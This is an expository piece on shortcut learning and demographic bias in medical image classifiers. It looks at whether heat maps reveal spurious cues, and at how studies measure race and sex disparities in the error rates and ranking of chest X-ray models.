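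## Whether heat maps reveal that a model relies on the wrong cue

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. For example, many pneumonia patients are too ill to walk to the radiology department, so technicians X-ray them in bed with a portable machine. A classifier that learned to recognize portable radiographs could then appear to detect pneumonia, even on test images from the same hospital, because the cue works there too.

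In a well-known demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them. But they had picked the training photographs to produce this flaw, so they knew what to look for. The medical cases that made heat maps popular for detecting shortcuts also raise the question of how much the researchers learned from the map and how much from other evidence.

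### Hospital markers, COVID-19 and chest drains

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on radiographs from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Of the NIH radiographs, 1.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 34.2% of Mount Sinai's. A network trained on both sets reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new radiographs from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

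The classifier did better on the mixed set than on either hospital's images alone because AUROC compares diseased patients with healthy ones, and in nearly three quarters of the mixed set's pairs, the diseased patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. Any cue that identifies the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

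The heat maps in this study come from a network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, not from the pneumonia classifier. The network was right for more than 99.9% of the radiographs from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its maps highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side. The maps show only that a network trained to identify hospitals used these tokens, but Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the case as a pneumonia classifier relying on hospital markers.

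Even that network could identify an NIH radiograph without the token. On average, 36 of the 49 squares in its map were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would probably not have removed the shortcut. The token stood out only after the researchers subtracted the map's average.

The evidence that the pneumonia networks exploited the hospital came from an experiment without heat maps. Zech and colleagues drew several sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 at the original hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. (The Indiana figures are imprecise, because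 only 39 radiographs there showed pneumonia.)

A network could also distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards without error. The researchers worked out why only by looking through the images themselves. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and its files had black and white reversed.

Heat maps were more helpful in the case of COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported accurate classifiers trained on positive radiographs from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources could perfectly separate the two groups. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar classifier. Its positive training images came from a collection mostly cropped from scientific publications, and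 its negative ones came from the NIH. They estimated that the classifier lost half its performance on radiographs from Spanish hospitals.

Their heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted side markers, arrows drawn on the published figures, image edges and shoulders, none of which would help a radiologist much in diagnosing COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suspicions by editing images. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The positive image's marker raised the negative image's raw score by 13.85, which multiplies the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The negative image's marker lowered the positive image's score by 5.63. In another negative radiograph, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the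 positive images, and the score rose by 6.57. Hardly any random patches had as large an effect.

They also trained networks to redraw negative radiographs to look positive, and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs, as one would hope, but also the markers and borders.

This is the best evidence that heat maps can detect shortcuts, because the maps suggested that the model used the shoulders and an experiment then confirmed it. But the researchers already knew how the datasets had been assembled, and averaging the images in each dataset shows the differences in markers and borders without any classifier. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, but their results support requiring the editing experiments at least as strongly.

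The chest drain, a tube used to treat a pneumothorax, is a standard example of a shortcut. Zech and colleagues note that many NIH radiographs labeled as pneumothorax show a drain. A classifier that relied on the drain could miss untreated patients who arrive at an emergency department. Testing the classifier at another hospital might not expose the problem, since doctors there use drains too.

Zech and colleagues raise this only as a possibility and don't support it with a heat map or a test. If a map did highlight the tube, the next step would be to compare the classifier's sensitivity in pneumothorax patients with and without a drain. Someone would have to record which patients have drains, but the comparison can be done without a heat map.

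### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Published cases can't show how often heat maps miss a shortcut, because researchers don't write papers about shortcuts they never noticed. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem by planting shortcuts themselves. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand radiographs, to grade arthritis in knee radiographs and to name dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a cue to the images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

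To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often it switched to the class associated with the cue. They counted it as a shortcut network if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They then compared heat maps using a standard index of how alike two pictures look. Identical pictures score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used the index for three measures:

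- Known-signal detection compares a shortcut network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern compares the maps that a shortcut network and a sound network produce for images without the cue. This imitates a user who doesn't know about the cue and has no images that contain it. A high score is bad, because the shortcut network's maps look normal.
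- False alarm compares the maps that the two networks produce for images with the cue. A high score is bad here too. A variant compares the sound network's map with the ideal map for the cue, to see whether the map wrongly suggests reliance.

These are the scores for bone age. All columns concern the tag except the one for blur.

| Method | Known signal | Known signal (blur) | Cause for concern | False alarm | Sound network's map against the ideal map |
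| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when a network relied on it, but looked little like the ideal map when a network relied on the blur, even though the researchers knew where the blur was.

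The last column is more troubling because the maps of sound networks also highlighted the tag. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of sound networks matched the ideal tag map slightly better (0.76) than those of networks that relied on the tag (0.71). Someone who rejected every network whose map highlighted the tag would have rejected the sound ones too. The logo that Clark and colleagues used also received extra attribution whether or not it had been useful in training.

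The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. But three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two kinds of network produced rather different maps. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with the shortcut, because Arun and colleagues found that retraining a chest classifier often changes its maps, and there is no comparison between two sound networks to show how much. In any case, a user with a single network to inspect has no sound version to compare it with.

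Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the shortcuts. They asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's outputs.

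Without a warning, participants who saw only the outputs gave the shortcut networks a median rating of 4, and those who saw heat maps gave them a 3. The maps seem to have made people a little more cautious, but a 3, the middle of the scale, is hardly a rejection. The median was also 3 among participants who had both the warning and the maps.

Only the group given both the warning and explanations from TCAV rejected the shortcut networks, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It has the same limitation as the warning, because someone has to think of the concept first. In the bone-age experiments, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the shortcut networks looked like the sound ones.

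The participants were judging dog breeds. Radiologists looking at radiographs might notice more, but they would still have trouble spotting a cue like the blur, which the maps barely showed.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply directly to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They object that the earlier measures are very hard to interpret. When they replaced heat maps with pure noise, the known-signal score was still 0.965, compared with 1 for perfect maps.

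Their alternative is to train a second classifier to predict from a heat map whether it came from a shortcut network. For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 sound ones to recognize simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on the maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the maps from the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

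With integrated gradients, the scores were between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of shapes and at least 0.98 on the other. On the second set, the classifier was almost always right even about images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would reveal the shortcut.

So the maps can contain information about a shortcut that people miss, which fits the low cause-for-concern scores. It's less clear that this counts as detecting an *unknown* shortcut, because the second classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by whether they relied on that cue. A hospital that could supply such a collection would already know about the shortcut. The test also used networks that recognized toy shapes, and nobody has shown that the approach works on radiographs.

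### Sorting thousands of maps

Another way to get more out of heat maps is to look at many of them together. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes a map for every image in a dataset and groups similar maps. It measures the similarity of two maps, h₁ and h₂, with a formula such as

s = exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖h₁ − h₂‖ is the distance between the maps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as the distance grows. It then links each map to its nearest neighbors and looks for clusters in the resulting network of links. If a classifier recognizes most horses by their shape but some by a copyright tag in the corner, the maps should form two clusters. A person then looks at a few images from each cluster and decides whether the classifier is using a sensible feature.

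SpRAy is promising because nobody has to name the cue in advance. Delzer and Bender tested it under difficult conditions, using small datasets in which up to 98% of the images in one class shared a cue. On artificial pictures where the cue was background brightness, SpRAy sorted the images almost perfectly. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, only 20% of the images in one of its groups belonged there. When the classifier had to recognize blond hair and the cue was the person's gender, SpRAy produced no usable groups.

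Delzer and Bender also had to do much of the sorting by hand, because automatic clustering almost never worked. They tried many settings, then drew boundaries around clusters on a plot. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could have reached the same result.

Some of SpRAy's failures may have revealed real shortcuts that the researchers had not intended to create. In the blond-hair dataset, it grouped people by background color. In a set of tissue slides, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some slides and, by chance, appeared in only one class of the training data. The researchers had no labels for the background or the bar, so they could not check how well the classifiers did without these cues.

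They also compared ways of repairing a classifier once someone has found a shortcut. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped invent. It redraws images until the classifier's output changes, and an expert then says whether the true class has changed too. If only the cue has changed, the redrawn image goes into the training set with its original label. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data took the expert's place. For smiling faces with a watermark, the method raised average accuracy across the groups from 51.3% to 79.6%. It had no effect on one version of the tissue slides.

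Most of the other repairs require labels showing whether the cue is present in every image, or at least in a sample, and poor labels can do harm. In one dataset of ovarian follicles, size was a shortcut for maturity. A method that penalizes sensitivity to the cue raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) reports the best results from rebalancing the training data and also training the network to keep disease features separate from cue features. Rebalancing also requires someone to have identified the cue.

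### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

A heat map can help confirm a suspected shortcut if the cue is visible and the user checks the right images and class. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class associated with that cue. If a bone-age network relied on a hospital tag, its heat maps could look normal for radiographs without one.

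But a user who can follow this advice can usually test the suspected cue directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. This test can show that a network doesn't rely on the tag even when its map highlights it, which the map alone can't show.

Using heat maps to discover shortcuts that nobody suspects would be more valuable, but it is much harder. The cue has to occupy a definite place in the image, and the viewer has to realize that it shouldn't matter. The side markers and shoulders in the COVID-19 radiographs met both conditions. A blurred background doesn't meet both, and a patient's race might not either, if a classifier used it as a shortcut. Even a highlighted lung proves little, since the classifier could be responding to the image's sharpness there.

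Some shortcuts are easier to find by examining the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks called shortcut detectives, each of which tests for a particular cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, that cue is available as a shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 radiographs, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It can find possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier, but only for cues that someone has built a detective to test.

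## What it means for a diagnostic system to be biased by race or gender

A classifier that used a patient's race as a shortcut would be biased in one sense of the word. Researchers who study bias in diagnostic systems measure at least four different things:

- Encoding means that someone could read race or sex from the model's internal features.
- Reliance means that the model uses that information in the diagnosis.
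- A disparity in ranking means that the model separates diseased from healthy patients better in one group than in another, so the groups have different AUROCs.
- A disparity in error rates means that the groups have different sensitivities or false positive rates at the decision threshold they share.

A classifier can recognize race without using it, use it without diagnosing any group less well, and diagnose a group less well without making more mistakes about it.

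### Examples with invented scores

Glocker, Jones and colleagues use a drawing of colors and shapes to explain why encoding does not prove reliance, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). The same point works with patients. Suppose a network has only two features just before its final step:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Difference |
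| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy man | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy woman | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Diseased man | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Diseased woman | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If a diagnostic network adds two features to get its disease score, every healthy patient might score 2 and every diseased patient 4, whatever their sex. A researcher might still be able to tell the women from the men without error by subtracting feature 2 from feature 1, even though the network never does that subtraction. So the discovery that networks can recognize race from chest radiographs, which radiologists cannot do, does not show whether diagnostic networks use race.

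Reliance, in turn, need not make the ranking worse. Suppose a classifier recognizes members of group B and adds 0.2 to all their scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of healthy patients | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Scores of diseased patients | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.55 | 50% | 100% |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.55 | 0% | 25% |

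The classifier ranks patients perfectly within each group, scoring every diseased patient above every healthy one. But at a threshold of 0.55, it misses one of the two diseased patients in group A and wrongly flags one of the four healthy patients in group B, so neither group is simply better off. No single threshold eliminates every error, but using 0.45 for group A and 0.65 for group B would.

A classifier could also produce the same scores without using group membership. For example, group B's patients might more often be X-rayed in bed, and the classifier might give higher scores to all images taken that way. A disparity in error rates therefore does not prove that a model uses race.

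A classifier can also rank patients more accurately in one group than in another and still have the same error rates in both. Suppose the healthy patients in each group score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The diseased patients score 0.5 and 0.7 in the first group, and 0.15 and 0.7 in the second. The AUROC is 0.875 in the first group and 0.625 in the second. At a threshold of 0.55, however, the classifier misses one of the two diseased patients in each group and falsely flags one of the four healthy patients.

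Real networks can also encode race less strongly without performing more equally across race groups. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, and tested them on radiographs from Stanford. Masking everything except the lungs and a margin around them made race harder to predict from the networks' features, and the AUROC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.566. But the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between race groups stayed at about 0.08, and diagnosis got worse overall. Cropping the image to a box around the lungs reduced the encoding less but lowered the difference between groups to 0.068.

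### Unequal training data

A disparity in ranking can arise when a classifier sees too few patients of one group in training. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained DenseNet-121 on NIH radiographs with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They gave the two sexes the same number of images per disease and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. (They followed the dataset in writing "gender", but noted that "sex" may be more accurate because radiographs show anatomy.)

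Networks trained only on men had lower AUROCs for women, and those trained only on women had lower AUROCs for men. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, its average AUROC was still significantly lower than with balanced data. For each sex, balanced data worked about as well as data from that sex alone, with no significant drop in AUROC. Two other network designs and the CheXpert data showed the same tendency.

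These imbalances are more extreme than those in the full collections, where women account for 43.5% of the NIH radiographs and about 40% of CheXpert's. The experiment shows what could go wrong with a badly skewed dataset, but it is weaker evidence that classifiers trained on the usual collections rank women's radiographs less accurately.

Results for skin images were less symmetrical. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) used a public archive to build training sets with seven different proportions of women. Each set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, and equal numbers of patients under and over 60. When at least 75% of the patients were men, the networks did better on men. But when 75% or 95% were women, an ordinary network did equally well on both sexes. It did worse on men only when the training set contained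 no men, and that gap was smaller than the one for women when the set contained no women.

Training data with 5% men was enough for men, but 25% women was not for women. Raumanns and colleagues trained only five networks of each type per proportion and deliberately did no significance tests, so chance may account for some of this asymmetry. Two methods meant to reduce bias, one of which penalizes features that reveal the patient's sex, did little when most of the training patients were men. The networks performed best on the youngest patients even when most of the training patients were old, so collecting more images of older patients would probably not be enough to remove that disparity.

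The mix of groups in the training data doesn't always predict whether a system will perform equally well on them. Raumanns and colleagues cite a commercial skin-cancer network that was trained mostly on data from men but showed no significant difference in performance between the sexes. They also cite *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* (2023), in which a network trained on a balanced set of brain scans did markedly better on women.

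### False all-clears

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of racial disparities in chest classifiers, examines error rates for the label "no finding". A classifier gives this label to a radiograph that seems to show no disease, so a false positive means that it has labelled a sick patient as healthy. If a hospital used the classifier to decide whom doctors see first, that patient would go to the back of the queue.

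Researchers trained DenseNet-121 on the MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and NIH chest X-ray collections, separately and combined, and used the same decision threshold for all patients. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, the model more often misclassified sick patients as healthy if they were women, under 20, Black, Hispanic, or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The error rate was even higher for some combinations of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In the NIH data, the rates were instead highest among men and people over 80, though the result for people over 80 is based on very few patients.

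Groups with more false all-clears had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because a classifier that was simply less accurate for some group would make more errors of both kinds. Their reasoning counts against random noise, but a shift in scores produces the same pattern, as groups A and B show, even when the classifier ranks the patients within each group perfectly. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports the same inverse relation for a newer kind of chest model, whose rates of false all-clears differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

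Two published comments disputed the conclusion. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, argued that researchers must rule out other differences between groups before attributing a disparity to race or sex. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, made a similar point with figures from CheXpert. Among women over 40, "no finding" applies to 7% of white patients and 9% of Asian and Black patients. Among women under 40, it applies to 15% of white, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black patients. The rate of false all-clears counts only sick patients, so a difference in how common disease is does not by itself change it. But a network that has learned that young people are usually healthy may give higher "no finding" scores to young patients, even sick ones.

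Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the labels. Suppose doctors missed disease in 20 of 100 sick Black patients, so those 20 patients' radiographs are labeled "no finding". A classifier that had learned to copy the doctors would match all 20 labels and appear to make no errors on them, while one that detected the disease would be marked wrong 20 times. The test is therefore informative only if its labels are correct for every group. But the training labels come from the same source, and if they are also correct, the classifier could not have learned to underdiagnose from them.

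This is a good objection to the idea that the classifiers learned doctors' bias from the labels, but it doesn't rule out other causes. A classifier trained on perfect labels can still do worse on a group that is rare in its training data.

Glocker and colleagues, who include all three authors of that comment, then checked how much of the disparity other differences could explain. They trained DenseNet-121 on the same collections and set the threshold so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. They also drew new test sets from the same patients, in which the race groups had equal size, similar ages and equal rates of disease. These are the results for Boston:

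| | White | Asian | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No finding": AUROC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| "No finding": false all-clears | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| The same, in matched test sets | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Effusion: AUROC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Effusion: sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| The same, in matched test sets | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Effusion: false positive rate | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
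| The same, in matched test sets | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The error rates differ between the groups even though the AUROCs are nearly the same. Matching the groups removed most of the disparity in false all-clears, and all of it at Stanford, but the network still missed more cases of effusion in Black patients at both hospitals. The disparities changed little when Glocker and colleagues tested each network on the other hospital's patients, which suggests that they came largely from the make-up of the test groups rather than from something peculiar to one training set.

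Even a complete explanation of a disparity in missed diagnoses would not make it harmless. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that a group whose members are wrongly cleared of disease more often is at a disadvantage, even if the cause is a lower rate of disease in that group. A Black patient whose effusion is missed is no better off if the reason was age. The explanation still matters for fixing the classifier, because correcting labels, collecting more images and moving a threshold address different causes.

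### Ranking and error rates in 133 models

Most of this evidence comes from one or two network designs and a few labels. To test whether the pattern is general, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues compared 133 models on more than 700,000 images from ten public datasets in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026).

Each model uses an encoder, an existing network that turns an image into a list of features, and then computes a weighted sum of those features. Lotfinia and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and fitted the weights separately for each finding. Nine encoders and 13 findings gave 117 chest models, and the other 16 models detect skin cancer or glaucoma. Each model has a single threshold, set to catch 80% of the positive cases in data kept out of training.

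For each measure, they subtracted the lowest group's value from the highest group's. This difference is almost always above zero, even for a model that works equally well for everyone, because each group is only a sample, so they resampled the test patients 1,000 times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients instead of images because several radiographs of one person are not independent evidence. To measure the effect of this choice, they shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. A test that treated each image as independent still found a statistically significant difference in false positive rate 52% of the time, compared with 5% for the test that resampled patients. Some disparities in the literature may therefore be noise, although most don't seem to be. When the researchers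 roughly corrected the published results of four chest studies for repeated images, 16 of 21 differences in error rates remained significant.

Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race. Within each hospital, the 117 chest models gave these results:

| Difference between race groups | Boston | Stanford |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Median difference in AUROC (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
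| Models with a significant difference in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false positive rate (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |

In the typical model, then, the group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 healthy radiographs than the group with the fewest in Boston, and 6 more at Stanford. ("Healthy" here means only that the radiograph doesn't show the finding in question.)

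Combining data from the hospitals made the race comparisons misleading. Across all chest patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant difference in AUROC by race. But all the Hispanic test patients came from Boston, and about three quarters of the Asian ones came from Stanford, so comparing these groups partly compares hospitals. One pneumothorax model falsely flagged 34 of 100 radiographs of Asian patients and 11 of 100 of Hispanic patients, and nobody can tell from those numbers how much of the difference has to do with race.

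The group with the fewest false alarms often also had the most missed disease. In Boston, a single race group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as chance would produce. It was usually the Hispanic group. Among patients under 40, the typical model falsely flagged 13% of healthy radiographs from Hispanic patients and 28% from white patients, but it detected only 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. At Stanford, Black patients tended to have the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity, though the two coincided only slightly more often than chance would produce. This pattern looks like the shift between groups A and B. However, the evidence about missed disease is weaker than the evidence about false alarms, because no difference in sensitivity was significant within either hospital.

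The cause of the shift is unclear, but one possible cause is the way technicians take the radiograph. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Lotter (2024) found that technical settings, such as the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest, contribute a lot to networks' ability to recognize race. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter also reduced a disparity in underdiagnosis by using a separate threshold for each direction. But when Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients from the same hospital, with the same age band and X-ray direction, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant race difference in false positive rate.

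The encoder's training is unlikely to explain the race difference either. Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 models, most of them on encoders that they had trained further on chest radiographs in various ways. Within hospitals, the median race difference in false positive rate was 0.089 for encoders trained on the ordinary data, 0.096 for those trained on equal numbers of images from each race group, and 0.093 for an untrained encoder with random weights. A racial shortcut learned by the encoder can't explain that last result, so the cause must lie in the patients, the images, the labels or the weighted sum on top.

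The evidence that the models rank all races equally well is much weaker than the evidence that their error rates differ. In Boston, a difference in AUROC typically had to exceed 0.082 to be distinguishable from chance, and the median observed difference was 0.060. Lotfinia and colleagues also deliberately worsened the ranking for one group by adding noise to its scores. Their test detected the resulting difference in AUROC 64% of the time when it was typically 0.078, but only 25% of the time when it was typically 0.042. The test could easily have missed real disparities of several hundredths. By comparison, the convolutional network and the vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained differed by only 0.01.

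The pattern for sex was similar. In four of the five chest image collections that record sex, no model's AUROC differed significantly between women and men. In the fifth, from Spain, AUROC differed significantly in 8 of 54 models, and seven of those detected an enlarged heart better in women. False positive rates for women and men differed significantly in 93 of 117 models in Boston and 55 at Stanford, but in none of the 54 tested on NIH patients.

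Age affected how well the models ranked patients. In 64 of the 117 models, AUROC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals. Age also explained most of the disparities by type of insurance. The false positive rate differed significantly between insurance groups in 116 models, but in only 18 when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same age band. This gives some support to the critics of the underdiagnosis study, which had listed patients with Medicaid among the disadvantaged groups.

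The skin models showed no significant difference between lighter and darker skin on any measure. This is weak evidence that they perform equally well on both, because only 689 test images showed the two darkest skin types and the comparison would typically have missed a difference in AUROC below 0.074. Sensitivity differed significantly between women and men in seven of the eight models, and between age groups in all eight.

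### Correcting a disparity

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers who find a race or sex difference should check the threshold before retraining the model. They did not test any correction. If the difference is a pure shift, as between groups A and B, a separate threshold for each group removes it completely.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had raised several objections to using a different threshold for each group. Small groups provide too few cases to set a threshold accurately, and combining four race groups, two sexes and four age bands already requires 32 thresholds. Someone also has to decide which threshold applies to a patient, although race is partly a social category and people don't always report it consistently. And if the classifier ranks patients in one group less accurately, equalizing both error rates may require deliberately making it less accurate for another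 group. Lotter's thresholds avoid some of these problems because they depend on how the technician took the image rather than on the patient's group.

Even when a classifier has equal error rates across groups, its flags can be wrong more often in one group than in another. In the earlier effusion example, which used invented counts, 100 of 1,000 radiographs showed an effusion, and 53% of the classifier's flags were wrong. In a group where 300 of 1,000 showed one, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would make only 23% of the flags wrong. When disease is more common in one group than in another, only a perfect classifier can have the same sensitivity, false positive rate and share of wrong flags in both.

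A correction that works at one hospital may also fail at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest models on the Boston data, many with methods meant to make error rates more equal between groups. Several of these methods closed the gaps for other Boston patients with little loss of AUROC. The researchers then tested the models on data from elsewhere, for 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere.

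One model trained at Stanford gave false all-clears to women and men at nearly the same rate there. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, so a model that had passed a fairness test missed disease more often in women than in men. Yang and colleagues point out that the FDA does not require developers to test a model at outside hospitals.

Using only the original hospital's data, Yang and colleagues tried to pick models that would be fair elsewhere. Choosing the model whose features revealed the least about patients' race, sex or age worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups. Models that encoded more of this information also tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases that Yang and colleagues highlight. They conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, but concede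 that a model may encode such information without using it. A correlation across models can't show whether any one of them uses it.

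## Whether heat maps can detect race or gender bias

A heat map shows how one model responds to one image, so it seems a natural tool for checking whether that model uses race or sex.

Heat maps have exposed gender bias at least once, in photographs. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but correctly classified only 82% of the test photographs. Heat maps made with Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labeled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same. The retrained network correctly classified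 90% of a more balanced test set, and its heat maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

The maps also revealed a fault that a count of errors would have missed. Both networks correctly labeled one woman a nurse, but the first used her face and the second used her sleeves.

This worked because the cue was visible, had a definite location and was familiar. People recognize gender from faces and know the stereotype about nurses. But a highlighted face could also mean that the network was using age or a surgical mask. The misclassified female doctors and the lopsided training data pointed to gender, and both can be found without a heat map. Counting the men and women in the 500 training pictures would have revealed the problem before training began.

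### Networks that recognize race

In medical images, the cue may not be visible to anyone. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone, which radiologists generally can't do. For chest X-rays the networks distinguished Asian, Black and white patients, and for other images only Black and white patients. These are the AUROCs:

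| Image type | New patients from the training collection | Patients from other collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 | Not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | Not tested |

The CT and mammogram figures combine all the images from one examination. The article also gives 0.91 for hands. Not every network can identify race from medical images. Gichoya and colleagues mention an earlier study of 1,296 patients' chest X-rays in which a network reached only 0.66, and a knee X-ray model that could not identify race at all.

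The networks might have been using some ordinary difference between the groups, so the researchers tested how well such differences predict race without the image. Body-mass index gave an AUROC of 0.55, and breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 combined with age. Disease labels gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, far below the networks' scores.

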